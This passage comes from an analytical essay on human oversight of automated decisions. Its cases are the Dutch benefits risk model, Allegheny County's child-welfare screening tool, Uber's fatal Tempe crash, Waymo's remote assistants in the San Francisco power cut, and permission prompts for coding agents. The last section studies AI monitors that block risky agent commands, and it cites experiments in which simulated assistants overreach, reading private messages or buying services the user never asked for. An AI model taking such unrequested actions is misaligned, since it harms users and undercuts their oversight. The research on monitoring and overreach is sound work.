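The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)). If that is right, at most about 23,000 of those recognised were victims. Other victims may never have applied.

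The model did not select most of the victims. By January 2024, about 5,500 of the people it selected had been recognised as victims, roughly one in eight of today's total. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the government has recognised more people since that count. The other victims got into trouble after the agency checked them for different reasons, such as receiving large benefits, or after a separate team investigated childcare providers it suspected of organising fraud, along with the parents who used them.

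The agency's study also compared 1,200 files the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks. For childcare benefit, the other files came from people the agency had checked because they received large amounts. The researchers took equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as a stopped benefit or a small reduction. Excluding a group chosen because they were already recognised victims, 146 of the 500 people selected by the model were victims, compared with 145 of the 500 selected by the other check.

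Among people whose reviews ended the same way, being chosen by a model made almost no difference. The agency concluded that it had no evidence that reviewers treated people more harshly after the model selected them. This doesn't rule out harsh treatment, since reviewers may have been equally harsh with everyone. The law required them to send a reminder before stopping a benefit. But when childcare applicants had not fully answered a first letter, reviewers sent a reminder in only 71 of 221 files from the model and 14 of 197 from the other check.

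The study has other limits. Because the researchers fixed the number of files for each outcome, they could not tell whether the model's selections led to bad outcomes more often. The agency's own staff read the files, although two outside professors validated the design and results. The staff recorded what reviewers had done without judging whether it was right. The comparison group for housing benefit also proved unsuitable.

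The agency imposed some penalties with hardly any judgement about the person. It could refuse a personal payment plan to people it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Childcare applicants got this label after 3,085 of the model's 26,054 selections (12%). In some periods, a debt above a certain amount was enough for the label. A strict rule could therefore turn a small mistake into a large debt, and the agency could then treat the size of that debt as evidence of bad intent.

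The model's own contribution to the harm was to decide who faced these rules. The ministry found that it disproportionately selected single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. The expected loss for a family is

expected loss = chance of review × chance that the review leads to a recovery × amount recovered

The model mainly affected a family's chance of being reviewed, while the rules and the way the agency applied them determined most of what happened after a review. In an invented example, every family in two groups receives €10,000 and has underpaid its own contribution by €200. The agency reviews 4% of the first group and 1% of the second, and always finds the mistake. If it reclaims the whole benefit, families lose an average of €400 in the first group and €100 in the second. If it reclaims only the €200, the average losses are €8 and €2.

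Under either rule, the first group loses four times as much, which is unfair if it is reviewed more often because of nationality or poverty. But a family loses €10,000 over a €200 mistake only under the strict rule. If the agency had chosen the same number of families at random and kept the strict rule, it would have spread the harm more evenly without reducing it.

### What the inquiries found

The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the agency had broken the law and discriminated by using nationality as a risk indicator and to look for organised fraud. It also found that the agency had kept records of second nationalities it did not need. It fined the finance minister in 2021. Removing nationality would not have solved the whole problem, because another indicator measured how long a person had had a Dutch citizen number. The ministry acknowledged in 2022 that this was also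 linked to nationality.

The parliamentary inquiry of 2024, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), criticised the model itself more harshly. According to the agency's study, the inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators, that nobody had corrected it for bias, and that the agency had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. The inquiry concluded that using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

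Earlier inquiries had focused on enforcement. The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the agency's approach was disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later found that the agency had deliberately pushed enforcement to its limits and beyond. These findings fit the evidence that the rules caused much of the harm even without the model.

Someone could have noticed the bias much earlier. A deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. The agency evaluated the model's technical performance, the reviews and the results, but the Dutch Ministry of Finance admitted that until late 2019 nobody had thought enough about the model's purpose or its output as a whole. This was a failure of systemic oversight, because a reviewer handling a single file could not see that low-income single parents appeared too often across all the files.

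Outside oversight also depended on honest answers. In 2017 the tax service, which then included the benefits agency, told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The agency's director did not correct this statement until April 2019. The agency permanently stopped using the model in July 2020 because it had not properly documented the privacy risks.

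### Allegheny County's hotline

When somebody calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether a social worker should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped screeners make this decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that screeners have the caller's account and county records on the adults and children involved, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. The records contain hundreds of pieces of information, too many to weigh systematically in every case, so the tool reduces them to a score from 1 to 20.

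One model estimates the chance that the county will later place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. A placement score of 18 or more also produces the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite this label, a screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

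After the tool arrived, screeners still sent about 45% of calls for investigation, probably because the county investigates as many as it has resources for, but they chose different calls. Among calls that met the tool's threshold for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Investigations also became somewhat more likely to lead to help. The share that ended without the county opening a case or connecting the family to an existing one fell from 63% to 56%.

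### When the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that when the tool looked up certain facts about a family, the database sometimes wrongly returned a zero, so the screener saw a score based on an incomplete history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the records and compared them with those screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

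Among calls with the same displayed score, the chance of investigation differed a good deal depending on whether the score was right, so screeners were not simply following the score.

| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Mandatory label displayed, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
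| Mandatory label displayed by mistake | 57% |

Screeners were very good at recognising families whose scores were too low. Calls that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The screeners were much worse at recognising scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the calls with a mistaken label, compared with 34% of all calls with a label. That gap is about as small as the one between rejections of wrong and right advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Below the highest scores, screeners hardly distinguished scores that were too high from correct ones. So the study gives good evidence that experienced staff can catch cases a tool has underrated, but weaker evidence that they protect families from false alarms.

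The "right" score in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study is another output of the same model, so a screener who agreed with it was not necessarily right about the child. The social workers who visited the families provided some independent evidence. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had recognised real problems. But nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners dismissed, so the study can't show how many children the screeners missed.

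The study also could not vary the conditions of the work. Most of the scoring errors were small, and the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff, who have always worked with a score, would do as well. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use gives some reason to doubt it.

### Race and the argument over the tool

Three studies of risk scores in child protection have findings on race that can seem inconsistent because they make different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and found that the share of calls investigated fell slightly for black children and rose slightly for white children. Cheng and colleagues compared the Allegheny tool's decisions with those of the workers using it. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they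 found that the tool alone would have made racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. In the field experiment *Better Together?*, access to a score reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores.

These findings are compatible because a tool can be more biased than the people who use it and still make their decisions fairer, if each corrects some of the other's mistakes. *Better Together?* suggests this could happen when a low score prompts a worker to compare a black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Cheng's comparison supports keeping people in the process, but it involves a hypothetical county that, unlike Allegheny, lets the tool decide alone. A smaller racial gap also does not prove that workers identified the right children in either group.

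The county argues that the tool helps screeners use records they could not otherwise weigh in every case, and that it introduced the tool with unusual care. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill analysed the ethics of the tool before its launch and that an independent evaluation followed. It also cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain uses of such tools. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for being open about the fault, which other organisations might have kept quiet.

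Some of the research reviewed in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* argues that the child welfare system itself puts families at risk by watching some of them too closely and making arbitrary decisions about them. It also argues that tools such as Allegheny's build in these biases. Allegheny's tool uses records of contact with public services, so a family that has asked the government for help may look riskier than an equally troubled family that could pay for private help.

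De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among calls that met the threshold for the mandatory label, the share investigated did not vary with poverty in the child's neighbourhood. This is a good sign about how screeners respond to high scores, but it doesn't address critics' argument that poor families are more likely to get high scores in the first place. If the critics are right, a screener who corrects a faulty score to the intended one may restore the bias along with the missing information.

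### Why the overrides helped more in one place

Access to information explains part of the difference between the two agencies. When the Allegheny tool missed a family's history, the screener could find it in the records, and she knew what the caller had said. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the good results. They add that the scores came without explanations. A list of the facts behind a score might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led screeners to think they did not need to check the records.

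Dutch reviewers could also get information that the model lacked by asking for documents and phoning parents or childcare providers, though they did so in only 96 of the 600 childcare files from the model. They might have learned more by phoning more often, but that would have helped only if what they learned could affect the decision. Their agency reclaimed a mother's whole benefit over a small mistake, even if the reviewer was convinced that it was an honest one. Telling reviewers the score, or the reason for it, would not have changed that.

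The difference in officials' permission to disagree with the model therefore seems more important. Dutch officials left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 30% to 40% of the cases the model selected, while Allegheny's screeners declined to investigate 34% of the calls with a mandatory label. These figures measure different things, but their similarity suggests that oversight should not be judged by how often people override a system. Allegheny's screeners could decide that a high-risk family did not need an investigation. Dutch officials could decide that an application was in order, but they had little room to respond proportionately if they found a small defect.

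Discretion does not help if officials have no reason to use it in people's favour. The instructions left Dutch reviewers some freedom to decide when to mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent all of that person's later applications and changes to manual review. Reviewers used this freedom to add the mark in 233 of the 600 childcare files that the model had selected and in 186 of the 600 from the other check.

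Workload alone is a less convincing explanation. The Dutch agency matched the number of selected applications to the staff available, so the model should not have given reviewers more cases than they could handle. Allegheny's resources were limited too. But the limits gave the agencies different reasons to avoid a false alarm. In Allegheny, an unnecessary investigation takes up a social worker's time that another child may need. When a Dutch reviewer wrongly stopped a benefit, the family lost the money, and the agency had to deal with the mistake only if somebody complained.

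The 93,000 selected applications led to only 3,700 formal objections, or about 4%. Yet in the agency's sample, 46 of the 67 childcare applicants who objected or asked for a revision succeeded. This suggests that the agency could have learned a good deal by treating successful objections as a warning about its reviews. It doesn't mean that two thirds of all the decisions were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to object.

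Incentives may also explain why Allegheny's screeners corrected low scores much better than high ones. A screener who dismisses a call about a child who later dies can expect far more blame than one who orders a needless visit. The missing history probably also made mistaken low scores easier to recognise, and De-Arteaga's study can't separate the two explanations.

The rise in releases in Kentucky that Green and Chen describe did not last. Judges there had an incentive to ignore the risk score, which mostly recommended release, because they could be criticized if a defendant they released committed another crime. In Allegheny, the rise in investigations of the highest-risk calls lasted until the data ended, about 17 months after the launch. High scores there recommended the option that was safer for the official, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a mandatory label.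 Either could explain why the change lasted, though 17 months may be too short to reveal a slow return to old habits.

Kentucky also shows that freedom to override can increase unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Alex Albright in which the racial gap in detention grew after judges started using the scores. Judges followed the recommendations more often in whiter counties, and they overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable difference in Allegheny. An agency that gives its staff discretion therefore needs to check who benefits from it.

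The Dutch agency has since changed some of the conditions its reviewers work under. It has deleted "deviating treatment" marks more than a year old and clarified when staff may add them, and it no longer stops a benefit when it sends the reminder. At the end of 2024 it was testing a new model to select housing benefit applications. The agency now insists that a person always review the applications a model selects, but its staff did that with the old model too. The changes to what reviewers may do to a family seem much more likely than human review to prevent a repetition.

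## Self-driving cars, from the safety driver to the remote assistant

A person supervising a self-driving car may have two or three seconds to prevent a death, whereas a Dutch benefits official could ask for documents and wait for the answer, and a hotline screener in Allegheny County could read a family's records before deciding. Companies have tried two kinds of human oversight for these cars. In one, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the software fails. This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when the driver was not watching the road. In the other, the car drives with nobody at the wheel and sends a request to a remote assistant when it meets something unclear. This ran into trouble in San Francisco in 2025, when too many cars sent requests at once.

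### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

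| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What the car and the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane | No change |
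| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The software detects an emergency but holds off braking for one second |
| 1 | Bicycle | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The driver turns the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

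The car had slowed slightly by then only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the woman early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. So it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, which it predicted would stay still or move along the next lane.

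Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In any emergency that needed hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no warning when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have almost stopped the car by the time it reached the pedestrian, if the brakes had taken hold at once.

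The Volvo had collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a crash-dummy test by Thatcham Research in Britain, a standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

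Without those safeguards, the pedestrian's safety depended on the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

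### What the company did

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures to keep them attentive, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

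About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made this task simpler, so Uber gave the task to the driver and could run more cars. Drivers now sometimes had to look away from the road as part of the job, and they had no colleague beside them to notice if they were using a phone.

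The car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving and had received a reward for her performance. She chose to watch the show, so she bears some responsibility, but after 18 earlier cases Uber should have known that its drivers' attention was unreliable.

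### Why a good system is hard to watch

The NTSB calls the wider problem automation complacency, meaning that people perform worse when they monitor an automated system too little. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, which supports Bainbridge's warning about monitoring. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so a driver had good reason to expect an uneventful trip.

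Experience does little to correct a safety driver's bad habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car needs its driver to intervene once every 100 hours and she looks away a third of the time. She will miss a needed intervention about every 300 hours. If the software becomes ten times as reliable, she will miss one about every 3,000 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Until then, each harmless look at her phone makes the next one seem safer.

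Better software can reduce crashes even if it makes drivers less attentive. If the older car has ten emergencies in 1,000 hours, a driver who looks away 10% of the time will miss one on average. If the improved car has only one emergency in that time, a driver who looks away a third of the time has a one in three chance of missing it. But a company that still assumes its drivers catch 90% of emergencies will overestimate how safe its cars are.

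Like test drivers, drivers of partially automated cars sometimes stop watching. These cars can steer and keep a safe distance, but the driver must watch constantly. The NTSB also found inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes of such cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

### Whether driver monitoring helps

Driver monitoring uses a camera to detect when the driver stops looking at the road. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its new system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also put a second person back in the car, limited its speed to 25 mph and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

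NTSB's figures imply that a driver travelling at 44 mph at Tempe had to brake fully by about two seconds before impact to avoid the crash. The driver had looked down about six seconds before impact, so a chime after three seconds would have left her roughly one second to look up, understand what was happening and brake. A chime after four seconds would have come too late to prevent the crash.

The reports to supervisors may be more useful than the chime. In the three minutes before the crash, the driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. If she had done the same on earlier trips, a supervisor with the reports could have taken her off the road before the night of the crash. The reports are a form of systemic oversight of the driver, who was herself overseeing the car, and they don't depend on a reaction within seconds.

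Uber's experience is weak evidence that monitoring prevents crashes. The 18 phone violations show that recordings can reveal misuse when someone reviews them, but not that drivers pay more attention when they know they are being recorded. The NTSB said that the new camera and the second person begin to address the problem, but it did not measure whether either kept drivers attentive. Because Uber made several changes at once, even a perfect safety record afterwards could not have shown how much the camera helped. A camera also cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

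### A car that asks for help

Driverless services try to avoid depending on a person's reactions. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote assistants. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from a company that runs driverless trucks, explained that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request for assistance, for example by pulling off the freeway.

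Waymo's reply to Markey gives the most detail on staffing. Waymo had more than 3,000 robotaxis, which drove over four million miles a week in six American cities. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of Waymo's assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. An assistant answered one car's request, then waited for the next from any car in the fleet, without watching the cars continuously.

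Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean. In others, an assistant suggests a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion, and it keeps driving itself in the meantime. According to Waymo, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant spends looking at the scene, and the car resolves the vast majority of requests before the answer arrives. A car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres in three seconds, so an assistant can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo does not ask its assistants to.

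Waymo says its staff never drive the cars remotely. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff in the United States prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. Tesla, by contrast, lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report on the inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites an NTSB investigation that casts doubt on this. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A car that asks for help because it can't interpret a scene may also be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. It is probably better at rejecting advice that conflicts with a physical hazard, such as a cyclist entering the suggested path, than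 advice based on a mistake about what a sign or signal means.

Markey's office also criticises Waymo for using assistants abroad, partly because signals take longer to reach them. The typical one-way delay was 250 milliseconds for assistants abroad and 150 for those in the United States. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for assistants who only advise the car. The extra tenth of a second seems minor when an assistant takes seconds to answer. The office also objects that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need only a local driving licence, which seems more serious because they may misunderstand American road rules.

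### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But Waymo had also programmed them to request confirmation from a remote assistant in some cases, a precaution it adopted in its early days.

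Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. At a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars coped at first, but that by evening their requests were overloading the remote assistants. Some cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, instructed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

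The surge also delayed answers to police, firefighters and other emergency workers who called Waymo's hotline about the stopped cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff waited 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo later admitted to a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

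Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right for crossing dark signals. But the rule that made cars ask for confirmation was also part of their design, and it worked only when few cars needed an answer at once.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

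The average number of assistants busy at any moment is

busy assistants = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request every two hours. If a request takes 30 seconds, the cars keep about 4 assistants busy. If the company has 10 assistants and requests come at random and independently, then by a standard queueing formula all 10 would be busy for only about 1% of new requests.

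Now suppose that a power cut makes each car send twenty times as many requests, or one every six minutes. The fleet needs about 83 assistants to keep up. The 10 on duty can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about every 50 minutes. If a car can't move without an answer, it drives for 6 minutes and then waits for about 44, so about 880 cars are standing still at any moment.

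The average number of requests on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs in an emergency. A blocked lane or a confusing roadwork sign usually affects a few cars, and these requests are spread across the day. A power cut, flood or large street closure affects many cars at once, so their requests arrive together. Adding cars in the same city makes this worse, because a power cut would leave them all facing unlit traffic lights.

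The San Francisco backlog may have had more to do with requests arriving close together than with the total amount of work. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, the work would have taken 58 hours. The 70 assistants Waymo had on duty in February could have done that in 50 minutes. The count of 7,000 leaves out cars that got stuck, and some requests probably took much longer than 30 seconds, but the timing must have mattered a good deal.

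MASAI also sent uncertain cases to people, but a mammogram can wait for a second reader. A robotaxi waiting for help can block a street, so the company needs a way to reduce requests before a queue forms. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic signals, as Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

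One instruction to the fleet replaces thousands of separate answers, which moves the human decision from real-time to systemic oversight. A mistake in that instruction can also affect every car. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong. A fleet-wide instruction is safe only if cars can still recognise such exceptions.

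Remote assistance also can't solve every problem on the street. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult for an assistant who deals with one car at a time and then turns to a request from elsewhere.

### What the safety record includes

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, a few hours of blocked streets would not outweigh the improvement. But the figure is Waymo's own, and it depends on how the company chose and adjusted the human crash rate it used for comparison.

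The cars have also driven too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads. At that average rate, 127 million miles would produce fewer than two deaths, so even a record of none could be luck. Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm, such as a stopped robotaxi delaying an ambulance.

The 90% figure covers the cars and their remote assistants together, so it can't show how much the assistants contribute. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often people help their cars. Waymo called its request rate a trade secret and said it was not material to how well the cars drive, partly because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a reasonable objection to using the raw number to measure autonomy, but regulators would still need it, along with the number of assistants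 on duty, to judge whether a fleet could cope with another power cut. Markey's office says he has announced legislation that would include reporting requirements.

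## Coding agents that ask for permission

A coding agent writes and runs software on a developer's computer. It may ask for permission even when nothing is unclear, unlike a robotaxi, which contacts a remote assistant when it meets something unclear. Before the agent acts, it shows a permission prompt with the command it would run or the file it would change, and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. Developers can see hundreds of these prompts in a day. In a test published in August 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

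### Why the agent asks

A developer can read an agent's finished code, but the code doesn't show everything the agent did while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose passwords, without leaving a trace in the code. Claude Code's original settings were therefore cautious. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

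This is real-time oversight, and the developer has plenty of causal power because nothing happens until she answers, but she may not know enough to use it well. Prompts usually show a command but not its effects, and a command that runs a script looks the same whatever the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 user reports about agents and files. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. These users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.

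Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click without reading. But most commands are probably harmless, and if one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, doesn't get tired, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

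Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some of these choices may be sensible, since nobody needs to approve the same harmless command repeatedly. Researchers have to show people dangerous requests to learn whether they notice them.

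### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and the dangerous command did not run if they approved it. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of an automated check, an AI system that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

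| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check blocked 89.0%. If either could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about one more in every 175 dangerous commands than the check stopped alone.

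The person adds so little partly because the person and the check tended to miss the same dangerous commands. If testers had caught the check's misses as often as they caught dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, but they stopped 6. A second reader in breast screening is valuable because she finds cancers that the first reader missed, whereas these testers rarely caught commands that the check had missed.

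The combined figure also assumes that people would behave the same way with the check running. They might pay less attention because they rely on it, or more because they see fewer prompts. Whether the check or the user makes the final decision matters even more. If the check instead referred every command it would otherwise block to the user, and users answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands and stop only 137.

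The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, although part of it could come from comparing different people, if those who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts. But fatigue during the session can't be the main reason for the poor results, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start.

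### What the test leaves open

Like the participants in many automation-bias experiments, the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so a developer working on her own project might be more careful. But she would also see dangerous commands far less often than once a session, which would make them easier to miss. The test can't show which difference matters more, or how well people or the check would recognise a less obviously dangerous command.

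Anthropic's account also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check or the testers blocked. That share matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test. Gusto, a software company that uses the check, found that it blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. In the same announcement, it made the check the default for several subscription plans and said that business customers who used it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Responding to the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. But he noted that the check still missed 11% of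 the commands and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

Anthropic supports the test with data from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These developers did have something at stake, but they had not been randomly assigned to the two settings, so they may have been doing different kinds of work. An AI model also graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged minor problems more readily in sessions with the automated check, the 2.4% would be misleadingly low.

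### What independent studies add

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The rate was similar among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and the others (67%), and the difference could easily be chance. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits, but the answers suggest that inattention is not limited to paid testers.

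People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

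That is far above 13.6%, but the tasks differed in ways that probably explain much of the gap. Yan's prompts described only 18 actions, each in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Some of the overreach was also harmless enough that refusing it hardly mattered. For example, 88% of the people who approved every action allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

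For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for the participant to decide. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, but participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still got prompts for most decisions, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Neither of the groups with fewer prompts blocked more overreach than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Cutting the number of prompts may not help if people don't know what they want to refuse.

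### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

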